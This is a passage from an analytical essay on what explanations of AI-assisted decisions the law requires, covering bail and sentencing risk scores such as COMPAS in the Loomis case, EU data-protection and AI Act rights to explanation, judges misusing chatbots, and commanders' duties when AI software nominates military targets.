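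The score alone would have predicted missed hearings and violent crime worse than the judge did, if both kinds of mistake count equally. Following it would have meant requiring bail from more people who would have behaved without it. So the judge was right, on the whole, not to follow every recommendation.

This trial is a fairly realistic test of an interpretable model, because the judge could see the inputs to a simple score. But it did not test the explanation separately from the score, since the judge received either the score with its supporting facts or nothing. The same judge also decided the cases with and without printouts, and may have applied lessons from the printouts to the cases without them.

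Judges elsewhere also often depart from scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research and find that scores have at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They find no sign that judges generally defer to the software. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score declined over time. Fears of automation bias in court may therefore be exaggerated, at least for the simple scores that American judges have used.

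Judges don't always improve a decision by departing from a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Virginia judges who departed from the recommendations tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. In a separate study of 62 judges, a minority did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one predicted little about how those defendants would behave.

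A judge who has relevant information that the software lacks can improve on its advice. A list of the factors in the software's score could help the judge identify what is missing, but the judge still has to know which missing facts matter.

### From experiments to real decisions

Online participants usually have little reason to check advice carefully. Those in the first apartment experiment received $2.50 however well they did. A judge may take more care, and has lawyers on both sides who can point out mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that errors could kill children, but everyone knew that no real missile would be fired, and the task did not resemble how armed forces identify targets.

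People can also be less careful in real work than in experiments. In the experiments, a quarter to a half of the advice was typically wrong, but an analyst might approve dozens of correct labels before meeting a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Laboratory tests may therefore underestimate how often people miss errors when they use accurate software every day.

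Most of the experiments also test one person at a time, whereas a targeting cell includes analysts, commanders and lawyers, who may catch each other's mistakes or reassure each other that someone else has checked. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to apply to such a group. The finding that extra detail can increase agreement with the AI without improving judgement is more likely to apply, because it has appeared in quite different tasks.

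### When explanations help

An explanation is most useful when checking it takes less work than doing the task again. Suppose a team receives 300 vehicle labels in a day, six of which are wrong. If identifying each vehicle from the original video takes ten minutes, checking them all takes 50 hours, or more than eight hours for each mistake found. If the software marks part of each image as the basis for its label, and an analyst can check that part in one minute, the total falls to five hours. This saving is real only if the software did base the label on the marked part and the quick check catches the same mistakes as the full one.

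How easy an explanation is to check depends on the output.

| Output | Explanation | What the user can check | What may remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement of law | The paragraph of the judgment it relies on | Whether the paragraph supports the statement | A later case that the software missed |
| "Missile launcher" | The marked part of the image | Whether that part looks like a launcher | A convincing decoy |
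| A forecast of five deaths | The number of people assumed to be in the building | Whether recent video shows more people | People who never go outside |
| A high risk of reoffending | The convictions that raised the score | Whether the record is correct | Whether this defendant will reoffend |

The last row shows why risk scores are a hard case. A judge can correct a wrong conviction record in minutes but cannot check in advance what the defendant will do.

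The user also needs time to check the software's answer and some information that did not come from the software. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes methods that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves from methods that help them understand the AI system and its reliability. The apartment experiments support the first kind, since transparency did not harm participants' performance when they made their own estimates first. A targeting team could have one analyst label a vehicle before seeing the software's answer. That would give the commander a second opinion, but it would use up much of the time the software was meant to save.

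According to *Is That Clear?*, methods that make people deliberate can reduce overreliance but tend to get worse ratings from users. A court or armed force that chooses software by staff preference could easily reject the version that helps staff catch the most errors.

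## What explanation courts and administrative law require

Helping people catch errors is only one reason to demand an explanation. Courts' rules about giving reasons long predate software, and they still bind judges who use AI. European laws now add a right to an explanation of the software's role in some decisions.

### What judges and officials owe

The European Court of Human Rights has long held that the Convention's right to a fair trial requires judges to give reasons for their judgments. They need not answer every argument, but must deal with any that could have changed the result. American law varies by state and by type of decision. In Wisconsin, under the state Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a judge misuses their discretion by passing a sentence "without the underpinnings of an explained judicial reasoning process" or by relying on an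 irrelevant or improper factor.

Officials have similar duties to give reasons, but these duties are less comprehensive. EU institutions must give reasons for their decisions, and a US federal agency must normally give a brief explanation when it denies an application. English law imposes no general duty on officials to give reasons, although statutes and past court rulings require them for many kinds of decision.

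Juries are the main exception. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2010 that a jury may convict without giving reasons, as long as the accused can understand the verdict from, for example, the indictment and the judge's questions to the jury. Courts also make many discretionary rulings without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court declines to hear thousands of appeals a year and hardly ever explains why.

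A judge's reasons give the losing side and a higher court something to check. They can also make a result easier to accept and guide later judges. Writing them also disciplines the judge, who may discover in the process that the conclusion doesn't follow.

A good draft from a language model could do most of this, but it doesn't discipline the thinking of a judge who signs it without working through the argument. A persuasive draft might even do harm by helping a badly considered decision survive an appeal.

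Since a 1943 Supreme Court ruling, American courts have upheld an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision, so its lawyers cannot defend the decision with a better reason they think of later. This rule is a problem for the justification view, which allows people to supply a justification after the event.

### Loomis and the secret score

Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied involvement and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk-assessment product. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales: misconduct before trial, general reoffending and violent reoffending.

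The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores. The sentence was six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and could not check the score, because Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighted the factors. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin replied that Loomis could at least check the inputs. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including the number of times he had been arrested (12), and he was free to argue that the resulting score was wrong.

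That answer is only partly convincing. Loomis could confirm the 12 arrests, but he could not find out how much they had raised his score. The court could not find out much about the scoring either. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it compared men only with other men. The court approved the use of gender because it made the scores more accurate, but did not establish which account was right.

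Loomis also objected that the score described a group rather than him. The state's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had never been violent. The department expected its own staff to disagree with the score in about 10 percent of cases. The court concluded that judges could use their discretion in the same way.

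It therefore allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, on several conditions:

- A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
- The score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community.
- The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.
- The report must carry written warnings about the tool, including its secrecy, its reliance on group data, the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin and evidence of racial disparities.

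These conditions are difficult to apply. It is unclear what the score adds if the other factors must be enough to support the sentence, and when the score tips a close case, those factors do not fully explain the result. The sentencing judge later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. The judge's claim may well be true, since judges elsewhere often depart from risk scores, but he made it only after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and nobody could test it.

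Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Abrahamson said the court was wrong to refuse a brief from Northpointe. She cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests performed as well as COMPAS. If that result holds in general, courts gained very little accuracy by using a secret tool.

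The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017. That year a Kansas appeals court ruled that a defendant was entitled to see the full questionnaire behind a different tool's score. A federal judge in Texas also let Houston teachers go to trial over secret performance scores that could cost them their jobs, because they could not check the calculation. The Texas ruling went further than *Loomis*, since the teachers challenged the formula as well as the data.

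Deeks (2019), in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argued that courts are well placed to develop standards of explanation case by case, because different kinds of case need different explanations. But a court can develop a sensible standard only if somebody tells it how the software works, and a defendant like the one in *Loomis*, who pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer, is unlikely to have the money to find out.

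### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to such decisions have the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have made this right much stronger than it first appeared.

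The earlier ruling, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the lending decisions. As the National Law Review explains, the court disagreed and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses how much the ruling depended on that finding.

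The same reasoning could apply to much AI decision support. According to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*, Hamburg's data-protection regulator pointed out on the day of the ruling that organisations often use AI to prepare decisions in a similar way. Having a person formally make the decision is therefore not enough to avoid the rule. An official who approves nearly everything the software recommends may be drawing strongly on it, while one who often departs from it probably isn't.

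The later ruling was about what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, she received an explanation that was clearly unfaithful to the assessment. It suggested that her credit was very good and included a statement that certain data about her had "equal weighting".

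An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman the company had scored should receive the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that the woman could check the explanation.

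In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a woman whose credit had been assessed automatically had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company could not meet this requirement by giving her a complex formula or describing every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

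The word "actually" makes this requirement stricter than the equal-standard view would. A plausible reason is not enough if the software used a different one. This is closer to the counterfactual faithfulness that Doshi-Velez and colleagues described, although they recommended a similar standard for people and AI. A shop manager who had refused the same customer on a hunch would have owed her no explanation under this part of the GDPR. EU law has in effect adopted the higher-standard view for automated decisions of this kind.

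The CJEU also treated trade secrets differently from the Wisconsin court. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR did not allow an Austrian law that generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret.

A European defendant in Loomis's position could not simply rely on these rulings, because a separate directive governs personal data in criminal proceedings. An explanation of one decision also cannot reveal every problem. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, gives the example of someone who learns why an algorithm denied them benefits but learns nothing about bias in the underlying data or the influence of the private company that supplied the system. A single claimant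 can rarely investigate either, so regulators need the power to examine many decisions at once.

### The AI Act and its new timetable

The EU's AI Act imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these systems, including software that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The annex does not cover purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments before publication.

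Suppliers of high-risk systems must test and document them, design them to keep logs, and provide instructions for interpreting the output. Courts that use these systems must assign trained people to oversee them and tell the people affected. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them because the technical standards were late.

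| Rule | Start date for court systems |
|---|---|
| Courts and suppliers must support their staff's knowledge of AI | In force since February 2025, though the 2026 amendment weakened it |
| Article 86, the right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Duties on testing, logs, instructions, human oversight and notice | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities, unless their design changes significantly first | 2 August 2030 |

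Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right applies even if the decision was not fully automated, but it seems to require less explanation of the software. A judge might satisfy it by explaining that a score confirmed other evidence, without explaining how the software produced the score.

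It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amendment did not change its starting date, so the general date in *Article 113, EU AI Act* (2024) still applies. But the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not take effect until December 2027, and a court could hold that until then there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. A claimant could reply that Annex III already lists them and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The special rule for older systems supports the first reading, so a litigant would be unwise to rely on the right before December 2027.

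The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Someone harmed by a strike therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86, even if an EU country carried out the strike. The exclusion depends on the use, so a target-recognition product used by a police force for ordinary policing would be covered.

### Judges who use language models

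Most guidance to judges concerns chatbots rather than risk scores, and some of it followed mistakes. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes how a Quebec judge used AI to write a judgment that cited invented cases. Quebec's courts then jointly adopted guidelines that allow judges to use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have written, and to find information within a specified set of sources. Judges may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft reasons.

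The Quebec rules protect the discipline of writing better than a rule that only makes judges responsible for the final text. They may be hard to enforce, because a chatbot that a judge asks to "rephrase" a paragraph can also add a new argument.

In the United States, Judge Henry Wingate issued an injunction blocking parts of a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public education. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that Wingate's orders contained fabricated parties, made-up quotations and a nonexistent case. Wingate had told a US senator in 2025 that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order. In October 2026 an appeals court cancelled the injunction and gave the case to another judge.

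The parties could catch these errors because anyone can look up a case. They would have had much more trouble spotting a model's poor assessment of a witness, and would have had no reason to look for it unless they knew the judge had used AI.

In 2023 a Colombian judge ruling on whether an insurer should cover an autistic child's treatment asked ChatGPT several legal questions and printed the answers in the judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court examined the case in 2024 and found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached a reasoned decision before consulting the chatbot. It also called for transparency about such use. Outsiders usually have to take a judge's word that the decision came first.

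### Whether reasons need a motive

Some critics argue that AI cannot meet legal duties of explanation because it has no motives to report. The legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi, quoted in the Internet Policy Review essay, say that administrative law concerns the factors an official actually considered. In their view, people are not black boxes in this respect, because we commonly ask for someone's reasons, accept the answer and examine the decision on that basis.

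Slosser and Olsen, who wrote the essay, reply that the law requires an explanation of the decision, not of the person who made it. An official who refuses a permit acts for an institution and has to show that the facts and the rules support the refusal, which might have nothing to do with the official's private motive. Slosser and Olsen suggest a test resembling Alan Turing's, in which machine explanations are acceptable if they hold up as well as human ones. They add that legal systems introduced reasoned, reviewable decisions partly because people are bad at explaining themselves.

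This is a good answer to the claim that a lack of motives disqualifies AI. But it doesn't show that only the quality of the reasons matters, because courts sometimes ask what led to a decision. A Wisconsin defendant can challenge a sentence by proving that the judge actually relied on gender. In 2019 the US Supreme Court accepted that the government could lawfully ask about citizenship on the census, but stopped it from adding the question because its stated reason, enforcing voting rights, appeared contrived.

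A language model could write a flawless paragraph about a defendant's criminal record even though the defendant's surname influenced its output. Slosser and Olsen want institutions strong enough to guard against persuasive but false explanations. But an institution can do that only if it tests what influenced the output, for example by rerunning the case with a different surname.

### What an adequate explanation would contain

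Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, base rights to explanation on the value of being able to contest a decision. On that basis, and given the rulings above, an adequate explanation of an AI-assisted ruling would contain:

1. the software and version used, and the question it was used to answer
2. the facts about the person that went into it
3. what the output means, including the comparison group and the known error rate
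4. the facts that most affected the output, and a change that would have altered it, confirmed by rerunning the software
5. what the judge did with the output, and whether it made a difference
6. the judge's own reasons, including answers to the main arguments on each side
7. any part of the reasons that a language model drafted, and who checked it

Loomis's sentencing does reasonably well on some of these. Loomis knew that the judge had used COMPAS, which is not a language model, he could see the answers that went into it, and the judge gave other reasons for ruling out probation. But an expert witness testified that the court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Nobody outside Northpointe could say what had raised the score, and the judge did not explain what difference the score had made until after Loomis's challenge.

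Northpointe could have supplied much of what was missing without publishing its formula. Suppose it had rerun the assessment using only arrests that had led to a conviction, and found that Loomis's risk of reoffending fell from high to medium. His lawyer could then have argued that the other arrests proved nothing and that the judge should disregard the "high" rating. The judge might have agreed, or might have refused probation anyway because Loomis had so often broken the terms of his supervision. Either way, an appeal court could have reviewed a specific argument and the judge's response to it.

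## What explanation the law of targeting requires

Commanders have legal duties that they can't carry out without knowing certain things about the output of targeting software, and those duties determine how much explanation the law requires. No treaty requires the software itself to be explainable. Most of these duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but many of its targeting rules also count as customary law, which binds all states. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) says the duty to verify targets is probably one of these customary rules.

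### What a commander has to know

The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and it contains a similar presumption for buildings such as houses and schools. Commanders can apply these rules only if they can see how uncertain the software's output is. A yellow box around a truck looks the same whether the model's confidence is 99 percent or 60 percent. The commander needs that figure and some evidence that it is accurate, for example that about nine in ten labels marked "90 percent" turn out to be right. The Protocol does not specify how much doubt is too much. When the United Kingdom ratified it, it declared that the presumption about people applies only where substantial doubt remains.

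Article 57 requires planners to "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is a military objective. Verifying an AI label takes evidence other than the label. Suppose the software marked a house partly because of an intercepted phone call, and an analyst then cites the same call as confirmation. The file seems to contain two pieces of evidence but has only one. To avoid this mistake, the analyst must know which sources the software used.

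Under the proportionality rule, a commander must compare the harm that an attack "may be expected to cause" with the anticipated military advantage. To do this, the commander needs the casualty forecast with its range and main assumptions. If the software also recommends the strike, the commander also needs to know the value it assigned to the target.

Planners must also take "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. Sullivan, writing for the Lieber Institute, notes that lawyers read this as a duty to maintain situational awareness at all times. For planners who use software, that presumably includes noticing when a model starts making more mistakes, for example because the enemy has begun using decoys.

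Finally, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. To recognise this, an operator may need to know the reason for the software's output. Suppose that software identifies a house as a command post because a known officer's phone is inside, and the phone leaves 20 minutes later. An operator who has seen only "command post, 94 percent" may watch the phone leave and still approve the strike, not knowing that the identification depended on it.

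### The reasonable commander

The reasonable-commander test judges a decision without hindsight. In 1948, a US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, although it convicted him of other crimes. Rendulic had ordered the destruction because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. The tribunal thought his decision might have been wrong, but that he could honestly have made it based on what he knew at the time.

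The test excuses reasonable mistakes, but not ignorance that a commander could have avoided. Wolf quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international tribunal's prosecutor. The committee concluded that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate intelligence about targets. Whether a commander can reasonably trust an AI label therefore depends partly on what he or she did beforehand to learn about the software.

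Intelligence officers already assess human sources without knowing how their minds work. NATO forces grade a source from A to F for reliability and each report from 1 to 6 for credibility, where 1 means that other sources confirm it. A commander could grade AI labels in a similar way, basing the letter on the system's test record and the number on independent evidence.

This comparison partly supports the equal-standard view. An intelligence officer can ask an informant how close they were to the building and who else saw it, and the answers may change the grade. A language model will also answer such questions, but its answers may not reflect how it produced the output.

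### Sullivan's case against black boxes

Sullivan argues that opaque software undermines each of these duties. The rule of distinction calls for "reasonable judgment", which is difficult to exercise without knowing the facts. A commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information led the software to nominate it and how it weighed that information. In proportionality assessments, commanders may lose control of the decision without realising it, and the errors would be only slightly easier for investigators to detect afterwards.

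On proportionality, Sullivan cites Canada's position that a commander must have an "honest and reasonable expectation" about what the attack will contribute. A commander who strikes a target only because the software ranked it first doesn't have such an expectation.

The argument is persuasive for proportionality, where no test can establish the right answer. It is weaker for distinction, where Sullivan sees the most promise for AI. If a commander knows that, in the current conditions, 99 of every 100 trucks that a model labels as launchers are launchers, the label supports a reasonable judgement even if nobody can explain how the model recognises them. Soldiers have long relied on sniffer dogs to find explosives on the same basis.

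### Knowing when the software fails

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, distinguish foreseeability, which is whether users can predict how a system will behave, from explainability, which is whether anyone can find out why it behaved as it did. Sullivan conflates the two. Before a strike, the targeting rules mostly require foreseeability, since they concern what a commander expects and anticipates.

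Kwik and Van Engers think it unrealistic to expect commanders to audit an algorithm when lives are at stake. Commanders need a reasonable understanding of how the system will perform in the situation they face, including how crowds or enemy countermeasures might affect it. Their examples include the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. A main cause was that designers had put too little effort into finding the system's weaknesses, so its operators did not know about failures they could have prevented.

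This seems right for most target labels. A warning that labels are unreliable on desert tracks would help an analyst more than a diagram of the neural network. But somebody has to discover the weakness first, and explanations help engineers do that.

Kwik and Van Engers wrote mainly about robotic weapons and expressly excluded software that only supports tactical decisions. Decision support may need less foreseeability than they require, because an analyst can reject a wrong label, whereas an autonomous weapon acts on its own mistake. This depends on the analyst actually checking the labels.

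The disagreement with Sullivan is narrower than it appears, because the need for reasons depends largely on the kind of output. When the output is a factual claim that somebody could check, such as "launcher", knowing when the software fails can largely replace knowing why it chose that label. There is no agreed failure rate for judgements that a strike would be proportionate, so the commander needs the reasons for such a judgement or should disregard the recommendation. Reasons also matter when the situation is changing, as with the phone that leaves the house.

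### Verification as a series of choices

Wolf divides verification with AI into stages. Somebody decides which groups are lawful targets, chooses a method of classifying people, and selects the features it will look for. The software and its operators then classify each person, and finally identify and locate those on the resulting list. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, because a mistake at any of them can kill civilians. In 1999, for example, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken the embassy for another building, not because anyone considered an embassy a lawful target.

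Many of the features the software uses are proxies. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, and their uniforms are only evidence of that. Where fighters wear no uniform, software can combine many weak signs of membership. According to contested press reports, the signs used by Lavender, an Israeli system, include changing phones often and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, neither of which makes someone a lawful target.

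Somebody also has to decide how many of these signs are enough. The table describes a hypothetical city with 1,000 fighters. The first row uses Wolf's illustrative figures, in which a person who shows every sign has a 99 percent chance of being a fighter, but only half of the fighters show them all. The second row assumes that a looser rule finds 900 of the fighters and that 80 percent of the people it flags are fighters.

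| Rule | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the signs | 500 | About 5 | 500 |
| Most of the signs | 900 | 225 | 100 |

In both rows, the software does what its developers intended. A person chose the threshold, and a commander who doesn't know it can't tell whether the list contains 5 civilians or 225. Even a perfect explanation of why one person scored highly would not reveal this.

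Wolf's first precaution is therefore to measure how often the software wrongly marks civilians. The error rate also helps determine which further checks the law requires, because the law requires only "feasible" precautions, meaning those that are practicable in light of humanitarian and military considerations. If 20 of every 100 people on a list are civilians, a check that halves the error rate removes ten civilians per 100 names. If only one in 100 is a civilian, the same check removes one civilian per 200 names, and an armed force could more easily argue that the check isn't worth the delay.

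Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), objects to one version of that argument. It says a party that chooses a faster method of attack can't then use the resulting time pressure to excuse skipping precautions. This seems right for planned strikes on buildings, which can usually be delayed without losing the target, but it is less convincing for strikes on a launcher that is about to fire.

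Wolf doubts that an operator could retrace how the software combined dozens of signs. The operator could instead look at some of the underlying data and judge whether the result seems right, or check for something the software did not use. Checking for something new is probably the better safeguard because it adds information, but its value depends on what the operator checks. Confirming that a person is male, as Lavender's operators reportedly did, would leave most civilian men on the list.

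### Before the strike, in review and afterwards

States that have joined the Protocol must review new weapons and "means or methods of warfare" before adopting them. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers software that only gives advice. A review is the best time to ask for an explanation of the design, because reviewers may have months and can still refuse approval. Human Rights Watch warns that tests only partly show how AI will fail, and that engineers may struggle to find the source of a failure without an explanation.

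According to Kwik and Van Engers, a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. The law does not require a perfect weapon, and reviewers can approve a system on conditions, for example that operators use it only on vehicles in open desert. A commander who follows that condition benefits from the reviewers' work without repeating it.

After an unlawful or mistaken strike, the state has to find the cause in order to prevent another. If the model mistook a bus for a launcher, investigators need to know whether the cause was old data, an enemy decoy or a fault shared by every other unit's copy of the software. They cannot determine this from a known error rate alone. They can rerun the software if somebody has kept the same version and the data, which they could not do with a missile that destroyed itself on impact.

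Opacity may also protect people from blame. The International Criminal Court generally convicts only people who meant to cause a result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Kwik and Van Engers discuss the American trader Michael Coscia, whom a court convicted of misleading other traders with orders he planned to cancel. The court relied heavily on testimony that Coscia had asked for a program to do this. If he had asked only for maximum profit and the program had learned this tactic by itself, proving intent would have been much harder. A model that learned to recommend bombing people at home, because they are easier to find there, would raise the same problem.

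Commanders are easier to hold responsible if they knew about a weakness in an AI system and ignored it. This is a good reason to require a written record of known failures, but it also gives officials a reason not to look for failures.

### Who can demand an explanation

Sullivan accepts that governments will, and should, keep the workings of targeting software classified. But commanders' legal advisers, weapons reviewers, military investigators and legislators with access to classified information can still examine secret systems.

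Most of these people work for the government whose strike they are examining, so the legislators are especially important. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for US defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. A bipartisan Senate bill would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Contractors matter because even a legal adviser with every security clearance can't examine a model if the vendor treats it as a trade secret and the contract gives the military no right to inspect it.

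Courts offer less help to someone seeking an explanation for a strike than to a defendant seeking one for a risk score. American judges usually decline to hear claims about strikes abroad, and a government can cite national security to resist the International Criminal Court's requests for evidence.

Survivors depend largely on what the government chooses to publish. It could tell them whether the data were out of date and what has changed since the strike, without revealing how the model works. But officials first have to know that civilians died. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the UK Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm.

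### What the official texts require

Some official texts require that somebody be able to explain individual outputs, while others require this only for the data and the design process. The latest US proposal is a draft of the annual defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026. It would require systems to keep records of target selection data and "logic", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

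| Text | Status | Key wording | Does it cover individual outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's AI strategy (2021, revised 2024) | Shared policy | "Explainability and Traceability" | Possibly; systems must be "appropriately understandable" |
| US-led Political Declaration (2023) | Not legally binding | "transparent and auditable" | No, only methods, data sources, design and documentation |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding within the Pentagon | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Not expressly |
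| UK Ministry of Defence AI principles (2022) | Ministry policy | "appropriately understood" | Yes, both systems and their outputs |
| Demands by Human Rights Watch (2026) | Advocacy | "predictability, reliability, explainability, and traceability" | Not specified |
| US Senate committee's defence bill (2026) | Draft | "target selection data and logic" | Yes, but as a record |

The British wording fits the duties best because it covers outputs and requires the relevant people to understand them. But the word "appropriately" gives the ministry a lot of discretion. A 2024 ministry directive, JSP 936, sets out how staff should apply the principles.

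The American directive also calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. But it governs weapon systems, so it doesn't obviously apply to decision support such as Maven. The Arms Control Association notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition.

Sullivan regards the omission of explainability from the Political Declaration as a step backwards, and says that NATO's revised strategy kept the principle without setting any goals for it. One cause may be the belief that the best-performing models are the hardest to explain. The Declaration is still useful because it calls for auditable data sources, which support traceability.

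The Senate draft's requirements depend largely on what "logic" means. Developers could easily record the inputs, the software version and the threshold, but they cannot yet record a large neural network's complete reasoning. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which might help reviewers more than any single explanation. The Pentagon office that would check the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

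Human Rights Watch wants governments to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have adopted the safeguards it proposes. It does not say how much explainability would be enough. If it means a full explanation of every output, the moratorium could last indefinitely for systems that use neural networks.

### The UN weapons talks

Talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have produced draft rules for autonomous weapons. The December 2025 draft (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025) refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One delegation at the 2026 talks welcomed the addition of "predictability, explainability and traceability" to the text, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

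The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not turn this draft into a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that delegates weakened the mandate overnight, changing "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removing a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 before states decide whether it should be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, but the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block it.

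Even a strong treaty might not cover decision support, because these talks concern autonomous weapons. A separate UN exchange in June 2026 dealt with military AI more broadly, but it was informal. For the next few years, any international duty to explain an AI-generated target will probably have to come from existing rules.

### A sufficient target explanation

Under those rules, a sufficient explanation of an AI-generated target would contain the following items. The commander needs the first seven before the strike, and the last two can stay in the record for investigators.

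1. what the software identified, and why the law permits an attack on it
2. the sources behind the output, their age, and which evidence is independent of the software
3. the facts that most affected the output, confirmed by rerunning the software without them where time allows
4. how often such outputs are wrong in similar conditions, what threshold the software used, and who set it
5. any known weakness that might apply, such as decoys or unfamiliar terrain
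6. the expected civilian harm, with its range and main assumptions
7. the changes that would require cancelling the strike, and who is watching for them
8. the commander's own reasons, including the military advantage expected, the precautions considered and why the harm would not be excessive
9. the software version, the stored inputs and the name of each person who approved a step

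## The record of strikes planned with AI support

Old data can lead to a strike on civilians even when the software works as designed. The best-documented example is the strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026.

### What is established about Minab

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on the first morning of the US-Israeli war with Iran, while children were in class. The building was once part of a neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. But Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes satellite images showing that it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. By then it had a fence, three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt, and the watchtowers were gone.

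There is little doubt that the missiles were American. Fragments and video point to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. President Trump initially blamed Iran, but Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe (2026), in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school*, found that the open-source evidence contradicted his claim. Three missiles struck the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room.

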